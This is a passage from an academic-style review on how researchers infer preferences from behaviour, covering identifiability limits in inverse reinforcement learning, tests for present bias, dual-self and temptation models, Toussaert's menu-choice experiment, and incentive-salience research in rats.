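For quasi-hyperbolic discounting, removing the bias means setting $b$ to 1. This raises the weight of the next step from $b\delta$ to $\delta$, so the theorem applies to anyone who has the bias at all. A planner could try to avoid this by using a discount function that matches the person's at the first step. For a hyperbolic discounter with $k=1$, exponential discounting with $\gamma=1/2$ does so, but at the second step the person's weight is $1/3$ and the planner's is $1/4$. A second theorem by Skalse and Abate shows that if the two functions differ at any delay that the number of states allows, the same problem arises in some environments, though not necessarily in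 all. Their results also cover people who ignore everything beyond a certain number of steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), which models this kind of limited foresight, doesn't treat the rewards it learns as identifiable or apply them to new environments.

The theorems apply only to finite environments that always end within a fixed number of steps. Without an end, hyperbolic weights add up to infinity ($1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$), so the value of a plan can be infinite. The first theorem also requires that the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end, which is nearly always true.

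An environment that must end can never return to an earlier state, so the smoker's life satisfies these conditions only if every evening is a separate state. The theorems then allow a cigarette to be worth different amounts on Tuesday and Wednesday. A researcher who assumes that it is always worth the same can rule out many rival reward functions. Also, the theorems show only that a troublesome rival exists, and the one in the table is rather strange, because few people are thrilled to sign up for a gym and then miserable the next day whether they go or not.

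Other rewards that would produce the same choices are much easier to believe. Suppose a naive person values having a membership card in their wallet at +1, exercising at −1, and the benefits of exercise at 0. They still buy a membership 73% of the time and exercise 27% of the time after buying. This ambiguity is a problem even for a cautious planner who keeps the person's own discount function and only wants to hold them to their first plan, because that plan included exercise under the original rewards but not under these. Asking the person at the front desk whether they plan to exercise would help, and so might seeing whether they would pay a deposit that they lose by staying home.

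It would also help to watch a more patient friend with the same rewards, as with the two smokers who had different discount factors. The friend would usually join the gym under the original rewards in the table and usually stay home under the rival ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that a large enough group of exponential discounters who share a reward function can reveal both the rewards and each person's discount factor. But it is hard to tell whether people share a reward function. People who go to the gym regularly may be more patient than people who don't, but they may also just like exercise more.

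All of this assumes that the researcher knows the observed person's discount function, but in practice the researcher has to estimate that too. For sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agents, Abbring and colleagues prove that any values of $b$ and $\delta$ fit the choices if the researcher is free to pick the rewards. There may not even be a bias to remove. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* describes borrowers with consistent preferences whose patience varies at random. A borrower like this who is certain of being patient later has the same preferences and beliefs as a fully naive, present-biased borrower. Economists usually judge the present-biased borrower by the standards of a patient long-run self and conclude that they borrow too much, but that standard no longer seems right for the borrower with consistent preferences.

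## Telling present bias from changing circumstances

Suppose Carl and Dana each have two days to finish a form, and each finishes it on the first day 30% of the time. If they don't do it on day one, they have to do it on day two. Carl is time-consistent. The form takes him no effort on a quiet day and 10 units on a busy one, and each day has a 0.3 chance of being quiet. If he waits, the form will take 7 units on average, so he does it on day one if that day is quiet and waits if it is busy. Dana is present-biased, with $b=0.6$, and the effort the form takes her each day is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 units. If she waits, it will take 5 units on average, but on day one this feels like $0.6\times5=3$. She does the form on day one only if it takes less than 3 units that day, which also happens 30% of the time.

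Carl never makes a mistake. Dana puts the form off on days when it would take between 3 and 5 units of effort, even though she would have wanted in advance to do it on such a day. A researcher who knows only the dates they finish can't tell which of them needs help.

### Any rising pattern fits any time preferences

Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that this problem is general. In their model, a person has $T$ days to complete a task. Each day they learn the payoff from doing it that day, which is negative for a chore. Every day's payoff comes independently from the same distribution $F$, which the person knows and the researcher doesn't. Missing the deadline brings a penalty. The person has quasi-hyperbolic preferences and does the task when today's payoff is higher than $v_t$, the value of waiting. For a sophisticated person,

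$$v_t=b\,\delta\int_{v_{t+1}}^{\infty}z\,dF(z)+\delta\,F(v_{t+1})\,v_{t+1}$$

The first term covers the case in which they do the task tomorrow, and the second the case in which they wait again. (The second has no $b$ because $v_{t+1}$ already includes it.)

As the deadline approaches, fewer chances of an easy day remain, so the value of waiting never rises. A person who hasn't finished yet is therefore at least as likely to finish today as they were yesterday, whatever their time preferences. Heidhues and Strack also prove the converse. For any probabilities $0<p_1\le p_2\le\dots\le p_T<1$, any $b$ and $\delta$ above 0 and up to 1, and any penalty, some payoff distribution makes a sophisticated person finish with exactly these probabilities. They prove nearly the same result for fully naive people, and extend the theorem for sophisticated people to tasks that a person must finish, like the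 form.

A three-day version of the form shows how the distribution can hide the bias:

| | Time-consistent, $b=1$ | Present-biased, $b=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Possible costs on any day | 0 (20%), 7 (10%), 10 (70%) | 0 (20%), 4 (10%), 10 (70%) |
| How costly waiting feels on day one | 6.09 | 0.6 × 5.58 ≈ 3.35 |
| How costly waiting feels on day two | 7.7 | 0.6 × 7.4 = 4.44 |
| Finishes on day one | If the cost is 0 (20%) | If the cost is 0 (20%) |
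| Finishes on day two, if not done yet | If the cost is 0 or 7 (30%) | If the cost is 0 or 4 (30%) |

Lowering the middle cost from 7 to 4 completely hides the change in $b$. So a rush just before a deadline isn't evidence of present bias, although some researchers have used it that way. A falling completion rate would contradict the model for a single person, but it could also come from pooling people who face different costs.

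Researchers usually assume a particular shape for the payoff distribution, and their estimate of $b$ then depends heavily on that shape. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a time-consistent person has five days to complete a task, and their payoffs follow a uniform distribution. The researcher knows the exact completion probabilities, the mean and spread of the payoffs, and that $\delta=1$, but assumes the wrong shape. The true $b$ is 1, but assuming a normal distribution gives an estimate of about 0.82, a logistic one about 0.76, and an extreme value one about 0.56. Economists' usual assumption of extreme value shocks implies the logistic distribution when there are two options. More data may not help. In a variant with a naive person whose true $b$ is 0.9, the estimates eventually move further from the truth as the researcher observes more periods.

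Present bias may be hard to identify even in tasks with several deadlines, which look more promising because the completion rate rises toward each deadline and drops after it, and because the proof for one deadline doesn't directly apply. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, simulate a task with deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60 and a penalty of 20 for missing each one. They first simulate a time-consistent person with a 1% chance of a zero-cost day and costs otherwise spread evenly up to about 1,485. They then set $b$ to 0.8 and adjust the costs to fit the same behavior. With a 0.9% chance of a zero-cost day and costs up to about 1,090, a naive present-biased person behaves almost identically. Enough data would distinguish the two, but Heffetz and colleagues think the differences are too small to use in practice, and even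 these depend on having the right kind of cost distribution.

### Asking what waiting is worth

It would help to know how much a person would pay to be rid of the task, for example by having someone else file their taxes. Measuring money in units of effort, if Carl and Dana both put off the form, Carl would pay up to 7 to avoid doing it tomorrow and Dana only up to 3. Dana's answer doesn't prove that she is present-biased, because it also fits a time-consistent person for whom the form takes no effort with probability 0.3 and about 4.3 units otherwise.

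With more days of data, the answers constrain one another. Someone who waits only because an easier day may come must have payoffs that vary a lot, so the value of waiting should drop quickly as the days run out. For a present-biased person, it drops more slowly. Heidhues and Strack turn this difference into an exact test for sophisticated people. If the value of waiting falls from $v_t$ to $v_{t+1}$ while the completion probability rises from $p_t$ to $p_{t+1}$, then payoffs between $v_{t+1}$ and $v_t$ must occur with probability $p_{t+1}-p_t$. For any proposed $b$ and $\delta$, the equation for $v_t$ implies an average for these payoffs. If that average lies outside the interval, the researcher can reject the proposed values.

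The test needs a lot of data. In the example with uniform payoffs, five days of answers leave every $b$ between 0.82 and 1.28 possible, even if the researcher knows that $\delta=1$. With twenty days of answers, a researcher who knows $\delta$ can narrow $b$ to a tight range around 1, but one who doesn't still can't rule out $b=0.84$.

### Changes that affect only the future

Another approach is to find something that affects the future without changing what an action is worth today. Economists call the assumption that it does not change today's value an *exclusion restriction*. Suppose the smoker learns that cigarette taxes will rise next month. Tonight's cigarette costs and tastes the same, so if she smokes less now, this is probably because she cares about next month.

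Abbring and colleagues work out what such responses reveal about a sophisticated person. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two states in which smoking is worth the same today, such as with and without the announcement. In the second-to-last period,

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{smoke}\mid x_1)}{\pi(\text{abstain}\mid x_1)}-\ln\frac{\pi(\text{smoke}\mid x_2)}{\pi(\text{abstain}\mid x_2)}=b\,\delta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two states in how smoking now changes the expected value of the last period, which the researcher can calculate from the data. If the log-odds differ by 0.8 and $\Delta$ is 2, then $b\delta=0.4$. To separate $b$ from $\delta$, the researcher needs a similar comparison one period earlier. The person then also weighs the two later periods against each other, and this trade-off involves $\delta$ but not $b$. With two suitable restrictions, only a limited number of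 pairs $(b,\delta)$ can fit the data.

A believable restriction may be easier to find for groceries than for smoking. Abbring and colleagues suggest using the prices of rival margarine brands. These help predict next week's prices but don't change what a tub of one's own brand is worth this week.

Even when the restrictions are correct, the estimates are imprecise. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people over three periods with $b=0.8$ and $\delta=0.5$, and repeated this 100 times. The estimates of the product $b\delta$ were close to 0.4, but the separate estimates of $b$ and $\delta$ were scattered along the curve $b=0.4/\delta$. They could therefore estimate how much these people discounted the next period, but not how much of that was present bias. Abbring and colleagues attribute the problem to the restrictions, which don't capture preference reversals well.

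In an earlier paper on women's decisions about mammograms, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang claimed a stronger result, that enough exclusion restrictions identify $b$, $\delta$ and the degree of naivety for almost all data sets that the model can produce. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, show that this result does not establish identification. The restrictions give more equations than unknowns, so almost no conceivable data set satisfies them all. The data sets that the model can produce are therefore among the rare exceptions that "almost all" ignores. Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with a model in which three observations all equal $a_1+a_2$. It meets Fang and Wang's definition of identification, yet no data could separate $a_1$ from $a_2$. This refutes the proof, but Abbring and colleagues think the model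 may still be identified.

Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, instead relies on a final period. If an action is always worth the same in the same state, then changes in behavior over time must come from changes in what lies ahead. For a sophisticated person and $J$ states, Tsubota proves that $3J-1$ periods are enough to determine $b$ and $\delta$ uniquely if the researcher knows $J-1$ suitable pairs of actions or states with equal rewards and the data vary enough. For a smoker with two states, five periods would be enough. The estimates are again imprecise. In simulations with 9,000 people, 16 periods and a true $b$ of 0.85, the average estimate was 0.835, with a standard error of 0.157. That error is about as large as the present bias of 0.15, so many samples of this size couldn't rule out $b=1$.

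These results also assume that the researcher knows the distribution of the shocks. Heidhues and Strack drop this assumption, and in their examples, assuming the wrong distribution was enough to make a time-consistent person look strongly present-biased.

### When a changed plan proves inconsistency

Plans seem to offer more direct evidence. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), a paper on why people give away personal data, recommends a standard test for separating temptation from uncertainty. The test is to delay both options by the same amount, as in Thaler's apple example, and see whether people choose differently.

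In the experiment in which workers chose a free snack a week ahead, about 50% chose a healthy one. When the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again a week later, only about 20% did. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that time-consistent people could produce these numbers. Suppose that on 80% of days a person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit, and on the other 20% they have eaten too much and prefer the healthy one by 5. Someone who doesn't know which kind of day it will be should choose the healthy snack, because $0.2\times5$ is more than $0.8\times1$. If 62% of people know in advance which kind of day it will be and 38% don't, then $0.38+0.62\times0.2$, or about 50%, choose the healthy snack in advance, 20% choose it on the day, and everyone who changes their mind switches to the unhealthy snack.

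This story is rather contrived, and present bias may well be the better explanation. But we can't tell from the choices alone, and Strack and Taubinsky prove that this is true very generally. For choices between two options, the data contradict time consistency only if a person prefers one option in advance and then prefers the other *every* time. The same holds when a person ranks all the options on a scale, such as how much work to do today, if they always have a favorite point and like options less the further they are from it. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this type that found such a pattern.

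If the smoker plans every Sunday to abstain on Monday and smokes every Monday, her plans and choices are inconsistent. If she smokes on only 73% of Mondays, her plans and choices may be consistent. She might prefer smoking by 1 unit on those Mondays and abstaining by 3 units on the others, perhaps because her throat is sore then. On Sunday, she would compare an expected gain of $0.73\times1=0.73$ from smoking with $0.27\times3=0.81$ from abstaining, and sensibly plan to abstain.

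Changing circumstances seem to matter a lot. A study of food choices measured people's changes of mind twice, and the correlation between the two measurements was only 0.2 to 0.33. Strack and Taubinsky infer that stable differences between people explain 4–11% of the variation, leaving changing tastes and new information to explain the rest.

### Setting a price in advance and on the day

Experiments with tedious work face the same problem. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) studied choices about real effort as well as money, and found very little time inconsistency in the choices about money. In Strack and Taubinsky's simplified version of the effort design, people plan to do half the work on the earlier of two dates, but when that date comes they choose to do 45% on average. The usual assumptions give a $b$ of 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how quickly extra work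 becomes more unpleasant. Other assumptions about what people learn, and when, fit the same choices perfectly and give values from 0.15 to 8.17. Strack and Taubinsky also used the experiment's actual data and found that, even without the most extreme 20% of the individual estimates, $b$ could be anywhere from 0.66 to 1.12.

What could identify $b$ is a yardstick whose value doesn't change between the plan and the choice. Money that arrives later may be one. Suppose people state how much later pay they would need for a task. In advance, both the work and the pay are in the future, so $b$ reduces both equally and cancels out. On the day, it reduces only the pay, so they ask for $1/b$ times as much on average:

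$$b=\frac{\text{pay required in advance}}{\text{average pay required on the day}}$$

With $b=0.83$, someone who would agree in advance to do the work for \$10 would ask for about \$12 on the day. They may ask for more on a tiring day and less on an easy one, but if they predicted these days correctly, these differences average out.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) used this idea in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gave an estimated $b$ of 0.83. Their predictions of their later choices suggested they understood only 9–18% of their present bias.

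The estimate relies on the assumption that a later dollar is worth the same to people whatever they learn about the work. Suppose that on half of all days a task costs 4 units of effort and a later dollar is worth 1.2 units. On the other half, the task costs 8 and the dollar is worth 0.8, because an extra shift has left the person tired but better paid. This person would ask for \$6 in advance, but on the day would ask for \$3.33 or \$10, an average of \$6.67. The formula would then give $b=0.9$, even though the person has no present bias. Strack and Taubinsky consider the assumption plausible for this experiment, where the sums were small, so the estimate is much better evidence of inconsistency than a changed plan alone.

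It is weaker evidence that present bias is the cause, because the formula also assumes that people predict their circumstances correctly. People who always underestimate how busy they will be next week will ask for too little in advance. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2021) tested this by giving people information about their own past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and were consistent with this kind of optimism.

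Estimates of present bias also depend on the experiment's design. Experimenters often carry out only one of a person's choices, picked at random, so a choice to work now may have no consequences. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to be carried out. Studies also differ in how well participants foresee their own choices. In an online experiment by Cerrone and colleagues (2026), participants predicted they would choose 10% fewer tasks and actually chose 14% fewer, so they seem to have anticipated much more of the change than Augenblick and Rabin's participants did.

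A researcher could try the same method on the smoker by asking her on Sunday, and again on Monday evening, how much money, paid at a later date, she would need to skip Monday's cigarette. A higher average answer on Monday would suggest that her preferences had changed or that she had predicted them badly. It wouldn't show whether the cigarette had become more appealing because it was immediate or because the lighter was on the table.

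## Modeling temptation as two selves or two utilities

Present bias can explain why the smoker breaks her plan when a cigarette is immediately available, but not why seeing a lighter on the table can have the same effect. People can also feel torn between two things available at the same moment, such as a salad and a slice of cake. In an essay published by Chicago Booth, Richard Thaler asks why his dinner guests were happy when he took away a bowl of cashews. They could have stopped eating at any time, and someone who always picks the best option never benefits from having an option removed. Economists have modeled this kind of conflict as a planner managing short-sighted doers, as a long-run self that gives up some utility to control short-run selves, and as one person with two utility functions.

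### The planner and the doers

Thaler and Shefrin's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1977, final version 1981) treats a person as a small organization. A *doer* lives for one period and cares only about its own pleasure. A *planner* cares about the pleasures of all the doers over a lifetime. Thaler and Shefrin compare the conflict between planner and doers to the conflict between a firm's owners and managers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2017) describes their model as an early example of the two-system models now common in psychology.

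Suppose a person has \$100 for two days, and each day's pleasure is the square root of the dollars spent. The first day's doer would spend everything, for a total of 10. The planner would rather spend \$50 a day, for a total of about 14.1. It can use willpower to make the first doer less eager to spend, but if this uses up 2 units of pleasure, the total is 12.1. Or the planner can adopt a rule, such as leaving half the money with a friend, and get the full 14.1, but then the money is harder to get if the car breaks down on the first day.

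Saving under a compulsory pension plan may help reveal the planner's preferences. A person with no self-control problem can offset the plan by saving less elsewhere, leaving their total saving unchanged. If the doers were spending too much, the plan can raise total saving because it puts money out of their reach.

### Paying for self-control

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, describe a game that repeats every period. The long-run self first decides how much self-control to use, which changes what the short-run self wants but costs both of them some utility. The short-run self then acts, without any thought for the future. Since its response is easy to predict, the game reduces to a single maximization:

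$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[u(s_t,a_t)-C(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $u$ is the immediate utility of an action. In the simplest version, the cost of self-control is proportional to the pleasure given up:

$$C(s,a)=\lambda\Big[\max_{a'}u(s,a')-u(s,a)\Big]$$

The smoker values a cigarette at 3.5 and the next morning's cough at −5, with $\gamma=0.9$. Smoking is worth $3.5-4.5=-1$ in total. Abstaining is worth $-3.5\lambda$ because she has to resist a pleasure of 3.5, so she smokes if $\lambda$ is above about 0.29. If $\lambda$ became infinite on some evenings, the model would resemble Bernheim and Rangel's account of addiction, in which cues can trigger a hot mode in which the person has no self-control.

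Leaving random slips aside, a smoker with self-control cost $\lambda$ makes the same choice in the evening as a present-biased smoker with

$$b=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

Fudenberg and Levine find the same equivalence in a model of spending. So the present bias of 0.83 that Augenblick and Rabin estimated could also be a self-control cost of about 0.2.

The two explanations predict different behavior on Sunday. With $\lambda=0.2$, the smoker abstains on Monday, but resisting lowers her utility by 0.7 units. On Sunday she would sacrifice up to that much, measured in Monday's units, to leave the pack in the shop. The present-biased smoker with $b=0.83$ also abstains on Monday. If she foresees this, she has no reason to sacrifice anything on Sunday, because having the pack does her no harm.

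Savings raise a similar problem. For someone who lives off their wealth and has logarithmic utility, Fudenberg and Levine show that the share of wealth saved each period is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1+\lambda(1-\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and no self-control cost, the person saves 90%. With a self-control cost of $\lambda=1$, they save 82%, the same as someone with no self-control problem and a discount factor of 0.82. The researcher can tell these two people apart if both decide at a bank how much cash to take out and can spend it only later. Neither is tempted at the bank, so the person with the self-control problem saves 90%, while the other still saves 82%.

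### Salad and cake

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, do without separate selves. Their person chooses a menu in the morning and a meal from that menu at lunchtime. The value of a menu $A$ is

$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\big[u(x)+v(x)\big]-\max_{y\in A}v(y)$$

The *commitment utility* $u(x)$ is the value of meal $x$ when it is the only one on the menu, and the *temptation utility* $v(x)$ is how tempting it is. At lunchtime the person picks the meal with the highest $u+v$. Self-control lowers the person's utility by the temptation of the most tempting meal minus that of the chosen one.

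Suppose salad has $u=5$ and $v=0$, and cake has $u=2$ and $v=2$. A menu with both is worth

$$\max(5+0,\ 2+2)-\max(0,2)=5-2=3$$

The person eats the salad, but resisting the cake costs 2. If the cake's temptation rises to 4, its $u+v$ is 6 and the person gives in. The table compares these two people with someone who simply likes cake, with $u=6$ and $v=0$:

| | Resists the cake | Gives in to the cake | Simply likes cake |
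|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a menu with only salad | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Value of a menu with both | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Value of a menu with only cake | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Choice when both are available | Salad | Cake | Cake |

A researcher who saw only the last two people's meals would conclude that both value cake at 6 and salad at 5. But the tempted person would give up 3 units to eat somewhere that doesn't serve cake, while the other would give up 1 unit to avoid such a place.

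The table also shows how to measure the two utilities. Menus with a single meal reveal $u$. When the person resists, the fall in value from 5 to 3 shows that the cake's temptation exceeds the salad's by 2. When the person gives in, the menu with both meals is worth 2 for any cake temptation of 3 or more, so its value gives only a lower limit on that temptation.

Gul and Pesendorfer get around this with lotteries. For example, the person can resist a biscuit with $u=2$ and $v=2$. If a mystery dessert that is a biscuit 90% of the time and the irresistible cake 10% of the time replaces it, the temptation rises from 2 to 2.2. The person still chooses salad, but the menu's value falls from 3 to 2.8. Since a 10% chance of cake lowers the menu's value by 0.2, the cake's temptation exceeds the biscuit's by 2. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that for anyone who feels tempted but sometimes resists, choices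 among menus identify $u$ and $v$, apart from their zero points and a shared unit.

The proof assumes *set betweenness*, which means that if menu $A$ is at least as good as menu $B$, a menu that combines them is no better than $A$ and no worse than $B$. In the example, 3 lies between 5 and 2. Designers of recommender systems have adopted similar ideas. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives every item on a platform one value for enrichment and another for temptation.

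### Whose preference counts

The three models differ in what they count as the person's preference, and in the evidence that reveals it:

| Model | What counts as the preference | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and doers | The planner's ranking of whole lifetimes | How spending changes when a rule limits the doers |
| Long-run and short-run selves | The long-run self's total utility, after self-control costs | Decisions made ahead and on the spot, and payments to avoid temptation |
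| Commitment and temptation utility | The person's ranking of menus | Single-option menus for $u$, and the effect of adding tempting options for $v$ |

The last two models count the effort of resisting as a loss. If a cafeteria adds cake and everyone still eats salad, a researcher who looks only at meals will see no change, although the people in the first column of the table are worse off by 2 units. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, makes the same point about smoking bans, which could help former smokers who never smoke again by sparing them the effort of resisting.

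But trusting the morning's ranking is a normative assumption that these models don't prove. The person who gives in would choose the same menus and meals if they really did prefer cake and were too strict in the morning.

The models also differ in what can tempt a person. With proportional costs, the dual-self model is a special case of Gul and Pesendorfer's in which $v$ is $\lambda$ times immediate utility, so only immediate pleasures can tempt. It predicts that a smoker who feels strong urges but gets no pleasure from cigarettes will find them easy to refuse, unless the researcher counts relief from craving as a pleasure. Gul and Pesendorfer's $v$ can be high for something the person doesn't enjoy, which makes their model a better fit for "wanting" without liking. However, their model doesn't distinguish between kinds of temptation, so a high $v$ doesn't show that a cue caused the urge.

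### When resisting gets harder

In an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, which Fudenberg and Levine discuss, people memorized a number and then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With the real desserts in front of them, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. With photographs instead, the figures were 45% and 42%. Remembering a long number seems to make cake harder to resist, at least when the real cake is in view.

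Fudenberg and Levine explain this by assuming that the disutility of self-control rises faster than the temptation, so any mental effort makes further self-control harder. *Uphill self-control* (2010) develops the same idea for menus.

Rising costs make preferences harder to infer. Suppose resisting costs half the square of the difference in temptation, and add a frozen yogurt with $u=3.8$ and $v=1$ to the original salad and cake:

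| Available meals | Salad | Yogurt | Cake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad and yogurt | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 3.8 | – | Salad |
| Salad, yogurt and cake | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3.8 − 0.5 = 3.3 | 2 | Yogurt |

The person doesn't order the cake, but its presence switches their choice from salad to yogurt. This couldn't happen with proportional costs, because the cake would make salad and yogurt harder to choose by the same amount. A researcher who sees only the second row might conclude that the person prefers yogurt to salad. The lottery method would fail too, since it assumes that a 10% chance of cake adds a tenth of the cost that a certainty of cake would add.

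Rising costs also make the model too sensitive to timing. Under the formula above, resisting two temptations of size 2 at once costs 8, while resisting one just after the other costs 4 in total. Fudenberg and Levine (2012) acknowledge that such a large effect from a tiny delay is implausible, and revise the model so that recent self-control affects the present cost.

### An experiment with a forbidden story

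To test whether people avoid temptations they expect to resist, Toussaert had 120 participants write down a strange event from their lives. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter looked at it with visible surprise. Participants then had to watch a changing four-digit number, in most sessions for 45 minutes. They were asked to report the number five times and earned \$2 for each correct answer. They could read the story during the task, but then they would be paid for only four of the five answers.

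Beforehand, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, a free choice of whether to read it, and reading it for certain. Toussaert gave many of them the free choice regardless of their ranking, which showed what people who had wanted to avoid the choice did when they faced it.

About 36% of participants ranked no access first, the free choice second and certain reading last, as the person who resists the cake would. Random rankings would have produced this order 7.7% of the time. Only 2.5% ranked no access first and the other two equally, as expected of people who foresee giving in. Of the 27 people with the first ranking who then faced the free choice, one read the story, compared with a quarter of the others who faced it.

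This is good evidence that some people want to avoid temptations they can resist, which ordinary present bias doesn't explain. But the temptation was mild. Toussaert also asked people how much money or extra work they would give up to get a menu they had ranked higher. The share who fit the self-control pattern falls to 23% when only preferences they would give something up for are counted. Another third of participants had ranked the free choice first, a preference for flexibility that set betweenness rules out.

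There was also some sign that resisting took effort. Of the people with no access to the story, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those with a free choice. However, people's rankings affected which menu they got, and after Toussaert adjusted for this, the gap was about the same size but only marginally significant.

### Other reasons to avoid a menu

A person may avoid a menu without feeling tempted by anything on it. Suppose someone doesn't crave cake but dislikes deciding, which lowers their utility by 2 units. They value the three menus at 5, 3 and 2, just like the person who resists the cake. A researcher could tell them apart by offering salad with dry crackers, which neither finds tempting, because only the person who dislikes deciding would still lose 2 units. In Toussaert's experiment, the drop in perfect scores appeared mainly among people whose plans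 or preferences conflicted with reading the story, which is more consistent with temptation than with a general dislike of deciding.

The same three values also fit someone who resists without effort one time in three and gives in the other two, since $\tfrac13\times5+\tfrac23\times2=3$. Toussaert cites a proof by Dekel and Lipman that this holds in general, so choices among menus alone can never distinguish costly self-control from occasionally giving in. Telling them apart requires evidence about what people expect to do. Toussaert paid participants for correctly guessing what someone with the same ranking would choose, and only one of the 43 people in the self-control group guessed that this person would read the story.

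Guilt can make having a choice worse than having either option alone. Someone may feel bad about eating cake when salad was available, but not when cake was the only option. In the experiment, 6.7% ranked the free choice last and no access first, about as many as random ranking would produce. Guilt that people have learned from others can also lower $u$ itself, and choices among menus won't show this.

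People also avoid menus because of what others will think. The smoker might skip a party because refusing a friend's cigarette would seem rude, or eat at a vegetarian restaurant to impress a colleague. If she made the same choice when nobody could find out, concern about others' opinions would be a less likely explanation. Toussaert's participants left the lab one at a time and didn't know who had read the story, so they had little reason to worry about what the others thought.

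People who don't foresee temptation are harder to detect, because they don't avoid it. A naive person who expects to order salad without any struggle values the menu with both meals at 5, just like someone whom cake doesn't tempt. If the naive person then orders cake, the researcher can't tell whether they gave in or changed their mind. Of the sixteen people who read the story when they had a free choice, nearly half had expected not to. So a person's choice of menus shows at most the temptation they expect.

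Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) object that set betweenness excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Suppose salad alone is worth 5 to someone who is tempted by cake on half of all days and by crisps on the other half, and resisting either lowers the value by 2. A menu of salad and cake is then worth 4 on average, and so is a menu of salad and crisps. A menu with all three is worth 3, because something on it tempts the person every day, but set betweenness requires it to be worth 4. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini propose weaker assumptions that allow such cases.

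### Two systems in the brain

Fudenberg and Levine support their two-self model with a brain-imaging study by McClure, Laibson, Loewenstein and Cohen (2004), in which people chose between smaller, earlier sums of money and larger, later ones. Reward-related areas, including the ventral striatum and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the sums was available immediately. Areas in the lateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex responded to the choices whatever the delay. McClure and colleagues concluded that one system responds especially to immediate rewards while another evaluates rewards at any delay.

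Kable and Glimcher (2007) challenged this conclusion. They offered people \$20 now or a larger sum later, and found that activity in much the same reward-related areas rose and fell with how much each person valued the later sum. A system that responded only to immediate rewards wouldn't show this pattern. The stronger response in the earlier study could mean that people valued the immediate sums more. These results count against a completely short-sighted self in those areas, although other parts of the brain may still help with self-control.

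Both studies used money, which is an odd test of temptation because people can't consume it immediately. Fudenberg and Levine themselves find it puzzling that immediate payments seem to tempt people. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, relies more on behavioral evidence and argues that this evidence favors models with a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one over models in which a person plays a rational game against their future selves.

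The predictions about menus don't depend on whether the brain has two systems. Gul and Pesendorfer assume a single self, and the dual-self model reduces to a single maximization. Even if there are two systems, a brain scan can't show that the patient one represents what the person wants.

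## Separating cue-triggered wanting from cognitive desire

Economists' models of temptation don't explain where temptation comes from. Neuroscientists who study incentive salience have an explanation, and they can switch temptation on and off in animals. If cue-triggered "wanting" is a separate process from cognitive desire, a researcher might hope to measure its effect on the smoker's choices and subtract it.

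### Rats that approached a cue for disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained rats to associate a metal lever with an unpleasant taste. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who wrote the review of addiction with Berridge.) Whenever the lever came out of the wall, the rat got a squirt of solution three times as salty as seawater in its mouth. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. Another lever predicted sugar water, and the rats approached and nibbled it.

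The experimenters then gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the salt lever came out without any salt. On its first appearance, the rats went to it and were sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pressing it had never earned them anything. Their behavior toward the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored a third lever that predicted nothing. Once their sodium returned to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, even though they hadn't tasted the strong solution again.

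The rats' every experience with this salt had been bad, so a rat that relied on the lever's past value would have stayed away. Their attraction to the lever therefore diverged from its learned value, but it was consistent with liking. When the rats tasted the salt later that day, their facial reactions showed that they now enjoyed it, and most of them had already made such reactions to the lever itself.

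The rats also weren't making a mistake, since their bodies needed salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) combines an ordinary learning model with a drive to keep the body in balance, so the same taste is worth more to an animal that lacks sodium. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) likewise uses a utility function that depends on the state of the body. On these accounts, the injections changed how good salt was for the rats, and their behavior changed as a result.

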